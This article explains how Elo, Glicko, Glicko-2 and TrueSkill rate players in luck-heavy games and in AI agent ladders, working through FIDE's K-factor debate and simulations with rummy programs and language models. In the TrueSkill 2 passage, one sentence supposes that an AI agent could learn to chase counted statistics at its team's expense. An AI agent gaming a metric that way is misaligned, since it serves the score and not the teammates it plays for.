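Published results for FIBS provide a check on the derivation. The FIBS formula multiplies K by the square root of the match length and makes the win-probability curve steeper by the same factor, so match length doesn't affect the noise in the ratings. The derivation then gives a standard deviation of 41.7 rating points, the same as for K = 20 in chess, and a half-life of 602 points of match play. Both figures agree with those of Zare and Stocks, who calculated a standard deviation of 42 points and found a half-life of 600 to 650 in simulations of normal play.

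Noise also makes peak ratings misleading. Zare and Stocks simulated players on another backgammon server, GamesGrid, and found that a player with a true strength of 1800 reached a peak rating of 1890 on average within 10,000 points of match play. An agent's highest rating on a ladder will likewise overstate its strength.

Updating ratings in batches can also make them overshoot. FIDE publishes a list each month and uses it to rate every game played that month. If K times the number of games is more than about 695, which is 1 divided by 0.00144, the correction is too large. In an example from Krasenkow's letter, a player rated 2300 who performs at 2400 for 36 games with K = 30 ends up at 2450. FIDE now lowers K whenever K times the number of games would exceed 700, about where overshooting begins. Few people play enough games in a month for this to matter, but a bot could easily play 500,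 and FIDE's rule would then give it a K of 1.

### When the noise is as large as the skill

Luck in the game reduces the spread of true ratings but leaves this noise almost unchanged, because equally matched players have even chances in both chess and poker. The table shows how much of the variation in a rating list comes from skill when true ratings have a standard deviation of 30 or 170 points. Records of human games yield spreads near both figures.

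| K | Noise (standard deviation) | Games to halve an error | Skill's share, spread of 30 | Skill's share, spread of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 48 | 51% | 97% |
| 20 | 42 | 24 | 34% | 94% |
| 40 | 59 | 12 | 21% | 89% |

With a spread of 30 points, even K = 10 produces rating noise as large as the real differences in skill. If two players are picked at random from that list, the higher-rated one is the better player about 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for a spread of 170. Noise on this scale can't explain why FIDE's rating gaps were so exaggerated, since chess ratings spread over hundreds of points. But in a luck-heavy card game, it would be enough to make a 60-point lead reflect a real difference of about 30 points on average.

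A site can use the same arithmetic to decide how strongly to pull newcomers' ratings towards the average. Dividing the win rate's standard error, 0.5/√n, by 0.00144 converts it to about 347/√n rating points after n games against equal opponents. An imaginary draw carries as much weight as a real game, so adding two draws, as FIDE does, amounts to assuming that newcomers' true ratings have a standard deviation of about 246 points. If the standard deviation is 170 points, the site should add about four draws. If it is 30, the site should add about 134, and a newcomer who won five games in a row would start only about 12 points above average.

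A prior worth 134 games makes sense for people but may be wrong for an AI agent, because a superhuman program isn't a random draw from the human population. The prior would hold the program's rating down for a long time while it took points from everyone it played. A designer has to choose between overrating lucky newcomers and underrating very strong ones.

The best value of K depends on how quickly players' true strength drifts. Suppose a player's true rating takes a random step after every game, with a standard deviation of d points. A small K makes the estimated rating lag behind the true one, and a large K adds noise, so the total error is smallest when K is about 2d. In a game where coin flips decide half the results, the same improvement in play raises a player's true rating only about half as much, so d and the best K are also about half as large.

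This supports a player's proposal, in the discussion with Retired Actuary, that Board Game Arena cut K sharply for luck-heavy games. The site Backgammon Galaxy, however, recently raised its K slightly. That could still be right if K was very low before, or if its operators care more about newcomers reaching their level quickly than about precise ratings for top players.

### The dispute over K in chess

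The best-known argument about K began with *The Sonas Rating Formula* (Sonas, 2002). Sonas recalculated ratings for games played between 1994 and 2001 with various formulas and compared how well they predicted later results. A K of 24 predicted results best, and even 40 was more accurate than the 10 that FIDE used for top players.

In 2009 FIDE was about to double its K-factors. John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, asked for proof that this would make ratings more accurate. He argued that results vary a lot from one tournament to the next, so there was no obvious reason why giving more weight to the latest one would improve predictions. He also worried about cheating, because ratings decided who qualified for major events and a larger K would let a player gain more from a few fixed games.

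Sonas (2009), in *Rating debate*, replied that the 2002 article contained the proof, but offered to repeat the work on FIDE's official data and publish the results whatever they were. Nunn (2009), in *Rating and K-factor*, pointed out that Sonas's system also replaced Elo's curve with a straight line, so its success didn't show that FIDE should raise K without changing anything else. This was a fair objection to the comparison between the two whole systems, but it was weaker against Sonas's separate graph of accuracy at different values of K.

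Nunn also recalculated the 2008 rating of one improving player, Farid Abbasov, who had played about 80 games. With monthly lists, Abbasov would have finished the year at 2554 with K = 10, 2572 with K = 20 and 2577 with K = 28. With a single annual list, the same results would have given 2576, 2646 and 2701. The annual figures at the higher K-factors show the overshooting described above. The example doesn't show which K is best, because nobody knows Abbasov's true strength.

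Sonas then did the new analysis, using all FIDE-rated games from 1999 to 2009 and a simulation that followed nearly all of FIDE's rules, including those for newcomers. The results changed Sonas's mind, and Sonas wrote in *Ratings Summit in Athens* (2009) that doubling K "could quite likely be a very poor move". The earlier work had used a smaller, unofficial set of games and looked for a single K for everybody, while most players already had a K of 15. FIDE sent the increase back to committee. Its present rules are a compromise, with a higher K for most players than in 2009 and the same K of 10 for those who have reached 2400.

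Sonas's data showed that Nunn was right to doubt the case for doubling K. This result doesn't transfer directly to card or dice games, because the best K depends on how fast players' skill changes and how much luck the game involves.

A letter in the same exchange from Hans Arild Runde, who ran a website of live chess ratings, is more relevant to AI agents. He distinguished predicting a player's results in the next tournament from measuring the player's real strength. A high K might predict better simply because it follows a person's current form. The form of a program with fixed settings doesn't change, so following its recent results only adds noise.

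### Frozen agents and updated agents

An agent is frozen if its developers don't change it during the test and it doesn't learn from its games. A frozen agent's first game is as informative as its latest, so a constant K wastes most of the evidence by giving older games less weight. At K = 20, the rating is never more precise than a batch fit to about 70 evenly matched games. A batch fit to 1,000 such games has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 42 for the K = 20 rating.

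A ladder can get close to that precision without refitting everything if it shrinks the agent's K to about 695 divided by the number of games the agent has played. Each new game then counts for less as the total grows, as in a running average. The batch fit is still better when the early opponents' ratings were inaccurate, because it corrects those ratings too.

One reason to keep a rating somewhat responsive to new results is that human players change even when the agent doesn't. They may find a weakness and share it, so an agent that won 60% of its games in the first month could win only 50% in the third. Its three-month average would then overstate how well it would do against the same people now. Researchers can check for this by fitting a separate rating for each month, which is more informative than using a larger K because it distinguishes a real decline from a bad run.

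A shrinking K is a serious mistake if developers replace the agent with a new version on the same account. Suppose the old version has played 1,000 games and the new one is 100 points stronger. Under the averaging rule, the rating needs about 1,000 more games to close half of that gap. With K fixed at 20, it closes half the gap in 24 games and all but about 6 points of it within 100 games.

GNU Backgammon is an example of an agent that changed. An older GNU manual describes it as gradually improving and puts its FIBS rating between 1900 and 2000, depending partly on its luck in recent games. Its later rating was about 2100. With noise of 42 points in each rating, a rise of 150 points would be unlikely by chance if the pool had stayed the same. A single average of the two ratings would have been wrong for both versions.

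A new account for each version keeps the records separate, but it also puts a strong player back at the starting rating, where it again takes points from its first opponents. Murphy and Beadles (1999) discuss restarts at 1500, and servers that give newcomers ratings they earned elsewhere, among the reasons why backgammon ratings creep over time. Starting the new account at the old version's rating avoids most of this distortion when the change between versions is small, and a high K for the first 30 games or so corrects the rest. Developers who open many accounts and report only the best are also selecting for luck. Among ten identical copies rated with K = 20, the highest rating will be about 64 points too high on average.

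An agent that keeps learning while it plays has no clear point at which to start a new account. Like an improving person, it is better rated with a constant K than with an average of all its games.

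## Glicko and TrueSkill compared with Elo

FIDE gives the same K to a player who finished 30 games last month and one who finished them ten years ago, although the older rating is a much poorer guide to current strength. Glicko and TrueSkill deal with this by storing a rating and its uncertainty for each player and calculating K from the uncertainty. The statistician Mark Glickman invented Glicko in the mid-1990s for two-player games. Microsoft later built TrueSkill for Xbox Live, where many games involve teams or more than two players.

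### How Glicko updates a rating

Glicko measures uncertainty with the rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of the likely error in a rating. In an example from the chess site Lichess, a player rated 1850 with an RD of 50 has a 95% chance of having a true strength between 1750 and 1950. A newcomer usually starts at 1500 with an RD of 350, which gives a range wide enough to include nearly all players.

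Fitting the full statistical model again and again would be too slow for a list of tens of thousands of players, so Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, derived a shortcut that needs no repeated fitting. It handles all of a player's games in a rating period, such as a month, together. The first step is to discount each opponent according to how uncertain that opponent's rating is:

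$$g(RD) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2RD^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \approx 0.00576$$

The discount flattens the Elo curve, so the expected score against opponent j is

$$E_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}}$$

Uncertainty about the opponent's rating flattens the expected-score curve in the same way that random hands did earlier. The formula is nearly the same, with this uncertainty replacing the luck of the deal.

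The next step measures how much information the games contain, which is greatest when they are close and the opponents' ratings are reliable:

$$\frac{1}{d^2} = q^2\sum_j g(RD_j)^2E_j(1-E_j)$$

The new RD and rating are then

$$RD' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2}}, \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2\sum_j g(RD_j)(s_j - E_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the actual score in game j.

Glickman's standard example has a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200, who beats one opponent and loses to two others:

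| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | g | Expected score | g × (score − expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | Win | 0.996 | 0.639 | +0.359 |
| 1550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −0.412 |
| 1700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −0.219 |

The last column adds up to −0.272. For these games, d is about 232, which lowers the player's RD from 200 to 151.4. The multiplier $q\,RD'^2$ is then 132, and multiplying it by the column's sum lowers the rating by 36 points to 1464.

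Someone could work this out with a calculator, but not for a whole rating list. The English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) points out that an Elo change can be calculated by hand after every game, whereas Glicko needs a computer program and all the games in the period. Grouping the games makes little difference in this example, since rating the three one at a time also gives 1464.

### K from uncertainty

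The multiplier $q\,RD'^2$ corresponds to K in Elo. In a single game against an equally rated opponent whose rating is certain, it is about 350 for a newcomer, 53 for a player with an RD of 100, 14 for one with an RD of 50 and 5 for one with an RD of 30.

Suppose a newcomer rated 1500 beats an established player with the same rating and an RD of 50. The newcomer gains 175 points and the established player loses 4.8. The established player would have lost 7.1 points if the newcomer's rating had been certain. A strong bot that joins a Glicko ladder at 1500 therefore lowers its first opponents' ratings much less than it would if everyone had the same K.

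Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost* that results against players with large RDs tend to have little effect. In lopsided games, however, a player who beats someone rated 400 points lower gains about a quarter more if that opponent has an RD of 300 than if the opponent's rating is certain, because the flatter curve makes the win less predictable. A player who loses to the opponent with the larger RD drops about a third fewer points. An agent at the top of a ladder that mostly meets new accounts benefits from both effects.

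The formula for RD does not use the players' scores. A win reduces RD by the same amount as a loss against the same opponent, and a game of chess reduces it by the same amount as a game of backgammon if the ratings and RDs are the same. RD estimates how precise the rating is, assuming the model is right, and Glicko does not check that estimate against how much the player's results actually vary.

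That matters when coin flips cap win rates. In the earlier example, an agent's rating settled at values nearly 200 points apart, depending on which opponent it played, and after enough games Glicko would give either rating a small RD.

### Inactivity, and agents that never change

Between rating periods, Glicko increases each RD to allow for changes in strength:

$$RD_{\text{new}} = \min\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2},\ 350\right)$$

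The site's operators choose c. For a rating with an RD of 50 to become as uncertain as a newcomer's after 100 idle periods, c must be about 34.6. One idle period then raises the RD from 50 to 61, and ten raise it to 120.

A frozen agent's skill doesn't change, so its c should be zero. Its K would then follow the averaging rule described earlier almost exactly. But a ladder normally applies the same c to everybody. With c at 34.6 and 20 even games per period, an agent's RD levels off at about 46. In a luck-heavy game where true ratings have a standard deviation of 30, that is larger than most differences between players.

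The starting RD also has to suit the spread of ratings in the game. The default of 350 gives a newcomer's starting rating about as much weight as one imaginary draw, but in a game where ratings have a spread of 30 points, it should have the weight of 134 draws. With the default RD in such a game, one lucky win raises a newcomer's rating by 175 points, nearly six times the spread of the whole population.

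Scrabble has both chance and hidden information, because players draw tiles from a bag and can't see each other's racks. The World English-Language Scrabble Players Association used K-factors of 20, 16 and 10, depending on a player's rating, when *RJR Ratings System* (Honeybun and Yong, 2024) proposed replacing them with a version of Glicko. Many young players had started at or near the rating floor of 300 and could rise only by taking points from other underrated players.

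Their version gives newcomers an RD of 300. It keeps the RD between 75 and 200 for players rated below 1600, and between 50 and 75 for those rated 2000 or more. The designers chose to have idle players reach the upper limit after four years because that is the typical gap between changes to the Scrabble word list. In one 17-game tournament, a player with an RD of 196 won 4.2 more games than expected and gained 194 points, or 46 per extra win. Another player, with an RD of 65, won 2.8 more than expected and gained 44 points, or 16 per extra win.

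Honeybun and Yong also changed the slope of the curve. A 200-point lead gives a 69% chance of winning in their system, compared with 66% in the old one and 76% in chess. This is the same as replacing Elo's constant of 400 with about 576. The slope allows for luck on average, but a player who drew both blanks still gets the same credit for a win as one who drew neither.

### What Glicko-2 adds

Glicko assumes that every player's strength drifts at the same rate, set by a constant c. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) replaces c with a third number for each player, volatility, which measures how erratic the player's performance has been. A newcomer's volatility is typically 0.06 on Glicko-2's internal scale, or about 10 rating points per period.

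When results are far from what the rating predicts, volatility rises, the RD grows and the rating moves faster. When results become consistent again, the RD shrinks. In the three-game example, which the documentation for the *glicko2* library also uses, the results aren't surprising enough to change the volatility much, so it stays at about 0.06. Glicko-2 gives a rating of 1464.1 and an RD of 151.5.

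This helps if developers quietly replace an agent with a stronger version on the same account. But a run of good cards can look the same as an improvement. Glickman's later Glicko-Boost system, an entry in the chess prediction contest that Sonas described, raises a player's RD if the month's score is more than 1.96 standard deviations above expectation. A correctly rated player will pass that test by luck about once in 40 months, so on a ladder with 10,000 active players, about 250 would get an undeserved RD increase every month.

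The boost can be large. In Glickman's illustration, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 out of 6 against much higher-rated opponents. The boost raises the player's RD from 120 to 153 before the system rates the games again. The player finishes the month at 2330, compared with 2265 without the boost.

ICCF (2025), the international federation for correspondence chess, describes its current rating system as an extension of Glicko. The original Glicko treats a draw as halfway between a win and a loss, although strong chess players draw more often than beginners. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) develops a system that accounts for this difference and demonstrates it on ICCF games. The refinement matters less in card and dice games, most of which rarely end in draws.

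### GXE

Some ladders turn a Glicko rating into a percentage called GXE, which is the estimated chance of beating a random opponent on the ladder. Pokémon Showdown, a site for simulated Pokémon battles, calculates it as the expected score against an imaginary opponent rated 1500 with an RD of 350:

$$\text{GXE} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + 350^2}\right)(r - 1500)/400}}$$

A player rated 1800 with an RD of 50 has a GXE of 76%.

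GXE is easier to understand than a rating, but it is calculated from a formula, not from a record of games against randomly chosen opponents. The 350 in the formula is the assumed spread of strength among those opponents. If the ladder's players actually averaged 1500 with a standard deviation of 170, the same player would beat a random one about 82% of the time. Most ladders choose opponents of similar strength, so a player with a high GXE may win less often than it suggests.

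### How TrueSkill works

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, give each player a mean skill μ and an uncertainty σ. In any one game the player's performance varies around their true skill with a standard deviation of β, and the better performance wins. The chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

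where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. TrueSkill has gone back to Elo's original bell curve here. A player with a true lead of β wins 76% of the time, as a chess player does with a 200-point lead, so β corresponds to the 200 points that Elo assumed for the variation in a single performance.

By default μ starts at 25 and σ at 8.33, while β is 4.17. Before each game, TrueSkill adds a small amount to σ in case the player's strength has changed. If the game cannot end in a draw, the updates are

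$$\mu_W' = \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{C}v, \qquad \mu_L' = \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{C}v$$

$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{C^2}w\right), \qquad C^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2$$

W is the winner and L is the loser. Each player's new σ is calculated from their own old σ. The terms v and w measure how surprising the result was. If $t = (\mu_W - \mu_L)/C$ and φ is the height of the bell curve, then $v = \varphi(t)/\Phi(t)$ and $w = v(v+t)$. Both are close to zero when a heavy favourite wins.

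The factor σ²/C is TrueSkill's version of K. Microsoft Research points out that when both players have the same σ, TrueSkill makes the same kind of update to the mean as Elo. Otherwise, the mean of the player with the larger σ changes more.

TrueSkill leaderboards show μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that puts newcomers at zero. Herbrich and colleagues call this the bottom 1% of the likely range, though on a bell curve three standard deviations below the mean is closer to the bottom 0.1%. A player with a mean of 30 and a σ of 5 has a displayed score of 15, while a player with a mean of 28 and a σ of 2 has a score of 22. The first player is probably better but ranks lower because their skill estimate is less certain.

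This display is awkward for comparing agents because an agent can climb the leaderboard by playing more games, without any change in μ. An agent can also fall after a win. Beating a much weaker opponent provides almost no information, so the small increase in σ before the game may be larger than the decrease after it. Microsoft Research gives this explanation for why a driver in *Project Gotham Racing 3* dropped about 50 places after winning a race against three lower-ranked players.

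### The same win in a luckier game

Suppose a newcomer beats an established player whose mean is also 25 but whose σ is 1. With the default settings, C is 10.26, and v is 0.80 because the players have equal means. The newcomer gains 69.4/10.26 × 0.80, or about 5.4 points. The established player loses less than 0.1.

A larger β can represent a luckier game. If β is four times as large, a true lead of 4.17 points gives only a 57% chance of winning, and the same result is much weaker evidence:

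| After the newcomer's win | β = 4.17 | β = 16.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's gain in μ | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Established player's loss in μ | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Newcomer's σ (8.33 before) | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Newcomer's displayed score (0 before) | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Even games for σ to fall to 2 | About 15 | About 240 |

The Python package *TrueSkill* assumes by default that 10% of games are draws, which raises the gains to 5.7 and 2.4. For a game that can't be drawn, the correct setting is zero.

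With a larger β, TrueSkill correctly requires more evidence before moving a player's rating far, but β is the same for every game. A newcomer's win therefore counts the same whether they held the best hand in the deck or the worst. Both TrueSkill and Glicko treat luck as noise that is equally likely to help either player, and neither takes the cards, dice or guesses into account. They can show how uncertain luck has made a rating, but they can't remove its effect on that rating.

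If a site leaves β at its default in a game with more luck, the ratings end up closer together. Herbrich and colleagues saw this on Xbox Live, where UNO and single games of backgammon had a narrow range of skills and realistic racing games had a wide one. The starting σ of 8.33 is too large for a population with a narrow range, just as an RD of 350 is in Glicko.

Luck causes a bigger problem for TrueSkill than for Elo. In Elo, a player who loses to a much weaker opponent drops at most twice as many points as after losing to an equal, because the expected score can't exceed 1. TrueSkill has no such limit. If two established players with a σ of 1 are 16.7 points apart, equivalent to about 800 Elo points, and the stronger one loses, the drop is nearly four times as large as after a loss to an equal. That is reasonable if the upset is evidence of declining skill, but in a game where coin flips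 decide half the results, the stronger player will lose about a quarter of these games without playing any worse.

*Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance* (Cowan, 2023) generalises Glicko with an adjustable "luck function" that changes the win-probability curve. The online card and board game *Duelyst II* uses this system, which outperformed Glicko-2 there. A curve that levels off below 100% would suit coin-flip luck much better than Elo's or TrueSkill's, but it would still give equal credit for lucky and unlucky wins.

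### Teams and more than two players

Elo and Glicko rate one player against another. A site that uses them for a four-player game has to split the result into pairs, for example by counting first place as three wins, even though those wins all came from the same deal. TrueSkill uses the whole finishing order at once. It adds up the performances of each team's members, compares each team with the one that finished just behind it, and repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing.

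TrueSkill's uncertainty about a player's skill, σ, falls most for players who finish in the middle. In Microsoft Research's example of eight newcomers, σ falls from 8.33 to 5.75 for the winner and to 4.87 for the fourth-placed player. The winner might be much better than everyone else, while the fourth-placed player has people both above and below.

Team results give less information about each player's skill than individual results do. Microsoft Research estimates that TrueSkill needs at least three games per player to estimate skill in an eight-player free-for-all, 12 in a two-player game and 46 in a four-against-four game. If two people always play on the same team, TrueSkill can't determine which of them is better. The same problem would arise in rating an agent that always has the same human partner in a card game such as bridge.

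Those estimates assume that the better player always wins, so that each two-player result provides one bit of information. Microsoft Research allows for up to three times as many games in practice, but even that may be too few in a game with a lot of luck. If the better player wins 75% of the time, each result provides only 0.19 bits, and the estimate of 12 games rises to about 60.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of results from a test version of the shooter *Halo 2*, using the equivalent of K = 24 for Elo. In two-player games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. TrueSkill was also slightly better in eight-player free-for-alls and large teams, but slightly worse in small teams, perhaps because adding up individual skills is a poor model of a game like capture-the-flag.

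TrueSkill was much better than Elo at finding close games, which is useful for choosing opponents. Each system picked the fifth of games it considered most evenly matched, and the other system tried to predict the results. In two-player games, Elo got 40.6% of TrueSkill's picks wrong, while TrueSkill got only 30.8% of Elo's picks wrong. TrueSkill's advantage in overall predictions was much smaller, and results from a shooter are only indirect evidence about games with cards or dice.

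*TrueSkill 2* (2018) is significantly more accurate than TrueSkill because it also considers players' experience, their kills, whether they belong to a squad, how often they quit and how good they are in other game modes. Microsoft Research had earlier defended using only team results, arguing that players would chase whatever statistic the system counted, even at their team's expense. An AI agent could also learn to chase these statistics at its team's expense.

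OpenSkill is an open-source alternative to TrueSkill that also rates teams and free-for-alls. It is faster because it replaces TrueSkill's repeated calculations with direct formulas by Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin. Licensing is another reason to use it. According to the Python package's documentation, Microsoft allows only Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects to use TrueSkill. Glickman's website, *Glicko Ratings*, places Glicko and Glicko-2 in the public domain.

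| | Elo | Glicko | Glicko-2 | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Starting rating and K set by hand | High RD, so the first results count heavily | High RD plus a starting volatility | High σ; displayed score starts at 0 |
| Inactivity | No effect | RD grows at the same rate for everyone | RD grows at a rate set by each player's volatility | No effect; σ grows slightly before each game |
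| More than two players | Only by splitting results into pairs | Only by splitting results into pairs | Only by splitting results into pairs | Built in, including teams |
| Luck | Ordinary noise | Ordinary noise; RD ignores how erratic the results are | Ordinary noise, but a lucky streak can raise volatility | Ordinary noise, with its size set by β |
| What an outsider can recompute | Each change by hand, from both ratings, the result and K | A period's changes by computer, from all the player's games and everyone's ratings and RDs | The same, plus the player's volatility and the site's settings | Changes by computer, but only with every player's μ and σ and the site's settings |

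## Simulations in which only programs play

Programs with fixed strategies are good for testing a rating system because they don't learn or tire. They can also play each other so many times that luck averages out and their true order of strength becomes clear. Researchers can then check whether a rating method produces that order, and how many games it needs.

### Six rummy strategies

In December 2025, Chakraborty and colleagues used this approach to test their hand-adjusted Elo formula for rummy. In the two-player version they simulated, each player gets 13 cards, then draws one and discards one each turn. The first to arrange a whole hand into sequences and sets wins with a score of zero. The loser scores points for the cards left over, up to 80.

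Two of the six programs, Random and Defeat-Seeking, are weak baselines. Random makes random moves, and Defeat-Seeking breaks up its own sets. MinScore chooses moves to reduce the points in its leftover cards, and MinDist to reduce the number of cards it still has to replace. A hybrid follows MinDist and breaks ties with MinScore, and an opponent-aware version of MinDist also uses the opponent's discards.

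Every program started with a rating of 1000. Each ordered pair of programs played 4,500 games, and the order determined which program went first. The 30 ordered pairs therefore played 135,000 games in total. The study's total of 270,000 appears to count each game once for each player.

After a game, player 1's rating changes by the difference between a final score, A, and a benchmark, B:

$$R_1' = R_1 + K(A_1 - B_1), \qquad \frac{B_1}{B_2} = 10^{\alpha D_R + \beta D_H}, \qquad B_1 + B_2 = A_1 + A_2$$

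$D_R$ is player 1's rating lead, and $D_H$ is how many more leftover points player 1 had in the starting hand. K is −0.625. It is negative because low scores are good, and its size keeps any single game from moving a rating by more than 50 points. The researchers set α at −0.0032 by assuming that, with equal cards, a player rated 500 points higher would finish with 2 points and the opponent with 80. They fitted only β, which is −0.01269, to the simulated games.

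The update is closer to ordinary Elo than it looks. If the winner scores zero, the loser scores L and the starting hands are equal, a winner with a rating lead of D gains

$$0.625L \times \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/312.5}}$$

This is the Elo update with 312.5 in place of 400 and a K of 0.625L. K is therefore 50 when a win leaves the opponent with 80 points, and 10 when it leaves the opponent with 16.

Because of this, the ratings no longer measure only who wins. Suppose two players each win half their games, but one loses by 20 points on average and the other by 40. The rating of the player with the smaller losses settles 94 points higher. That is reasonable on a site where people play for points, but it means the chance of winning can't be calculated from the rating gap.

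In the simulation, ratings settled after about 5,000 games per program. That is slow, since at K = 20 a rating error between well-matched players halves in 24 games. Defeat-Seeking probably caused the delay. It loses nearly every game, so its rating keeps falling in ever smaller steps, and the points it loses keep raising the other programs' ratings.

### Checking the rummy results against plain Elo

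Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their system separates players better than traditional Elo, with steadier ratings and more accurate predictions. They also ran plain Elo on the same games:

| Program | Average rating, plain Elo | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent-aware MinDist | 1402 | 65 |
| Hybrid | 1374 | 64 |
| MinDist | 1361 | 63 |
| MinScore | 1307 | 63 |
| Random | 529 | 50 |
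| Defeat-Seeking | 26 | 67 |

Plain Elo produced a similar order, so the ranking is no evidence for the new formula. With both methods, the order became clear only when ratings were averaged over long runs. The top two programs are 29 points apart under plain Elo, and if their ratings fluctuate randomly and independently, the weaker one would have the higher rating nearly 40% of the time.

The claim that the new system gives steadier ratings rests on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 3.2% to 3.4% for the top four programs under the new system and about 4.7% under plain Elo. But an Elo scale has no natural zero, so dividing by the average makes little sense. Starting every program at 2000 would have cut plain Elo's figure to about 2.7% with the same game results.

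Even a smaller standard deviation may only reflect smaller rating steps. Rating noise grows with the square root of K, so halving K reduces it by 29%, about the same as the reduction from 4.7% to 3.3%. The study doesn't state the K for plain Elo. If it was about twice the typical value of 0.625L, step size alone could explain the result.

The study reports an F1 score of 0.79 for its predictions. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is close to the share of winners predicted correctly when both players win about equally often. The study gives no F1 score for plain Elo, but the ratings in the table allow an estimate. Nine of the 15 pairings include Random or Defeat-Seeking, and in those the favourite should win about 99% of games. Someone who picked the favourite in those nine and flipped a coin for the other six would be right about 79% of the time. Picking the favourite in all 15 by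 plain Elo's average ratings would raise that to about 82%. The score of 0.79 therefore mostly reflects the presence of two very weak players.

A more basic problem with the hand adjustment is that the fitted value of β is negative. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that β must be positive, because a player dealt worse cards should have an easier benchmark. Taken literally, the negative value means that a hand 40 points worse raises a player's expected result as much as 159 extra rating points would. The minus sign may be a misprint, or the software may subtract the hands in the opposite order. If neither is true, the correction penalises unlucky players twice, first through their cards and then through a harder benchmark.

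The fitting procedure could easily miss such a mistake, because it scored each β by how well the rating gaps alone predicted winners, without using the cards. Each program also played 45,000 games, enough for the programs to have received about equally good hands, while a correction for the deal should help most in the first few hundred games. A better test would count how many games each method needs to put the six programs in the right order.

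### Recovering a known order

Researchers can also skip the card game and draw wins and losses directly from true strengths that they assign to imaginary players. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues did this in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) for Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play games against each other. With 40 games per pair, the rank correlation between the fitted ratings and the true strengths (1 is a perfect match) was 0.981 for ten players and 0.997 for fifty.

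One way to reduce the number of games is to use a scheduler that repeatedly fits the Bradley–Terry model and calculates the confidence that one player in each pair is better. Once that confidence exceeds 95%, the scheduler starts reducing the number of further games for that pair. In a test with fifty players, it cut the total from 49,000 games to 11,625, and the correlation fell only to 0.995.

The simulated players' strengths had a standard deviation of 220 Elo points, which is a wide spread for a game with a lot of luck. With ten players, each plays 360 games, which reduces the error in a rating to about 18 points. If true ratings had a standard deviation of only 30 points, the correlation between estimated and true ratings would be roughly 0.85.

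A simulation of this kind also assumes that each player has a single strength, which may not be true of real programs. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for two-against-two Pokémon battles, in which damage is partly random, both sides choose moves at once, and some of the opponent's statistics are hidden. Three of the agents, labelled FP, BCFP and DO after their training methods, beat one another in a loop: FP beat BCFP 83–17, BCFP beat DO 83–17, and DO beat FP 62–38. Multiplying the odds from the first two results makes FP a 24-to-1 favourite over DO, but FP lost that match. The Elo ratings also put BCFP 51 points above FP, although BCFP lost 83 of their 100 games. The results became less circular when the agents trained with more teams.

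### Adapting Elo to software agents

Programs can play far more games between rating updates than people do. As with FIDE's monthly lists, a large batch makes Elo's correction overshoot. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) gives an extreme example. An agent rated 1250 wins 65% of its games against an opponent with the same rating. Its rating should approach 1358, but after one batch of 400 games the classic formula, with the equivalent of K = 116, raises it to 8210.

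The cause is that Elo calculates the expected score from the old rating. Wise's version uses the new one:

$$R = \mu + K\,(W - E(R))$$

Here μ is the old rating, W is the number of wins in the batch, and E(R) is the number of wins that the new rating R would predict. E(R) rises with R, so the correction shrinks to nothing near the right value. With this formula, the same 400 games give a rating of 1356. Because R appears on both sides, a computer has to solve the equation by successive approximation, which is not a problem in a tournament between programs.

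Wise also considered strategy games in which the two sides have different armies, terrain and goals, so that winning with the stronger army is weak evidence of skill. Wise therefore distinguishes a contest (a game between two agents) from a comparison (a fair test of which agent is better), and notes that a fair comparison may require rearranging the results of several contests. A deal of cards creates the same imbalance, so organisers of poker tests for programs often have them play every deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. This works because a program, unlike a person, can play the second game with no memory of the first.

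### How leagues of language models keep score

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this duplicate format for ten language models playing two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for 900,000 hands in all. Duplication doesn't remove all the luck, because the models bet differently, so the two versions of a hand diverge.

Game Arena rates chess with a Bradley–Terry fit, but it ranked models at poker by the average number of big blinds they won per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9.

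An Elo rating based on match wins could rank the models differently, because it counts only who finished ahead, not how many chips they won or lost. Grok 4 finished third, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won a lot from weak opponents, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher.

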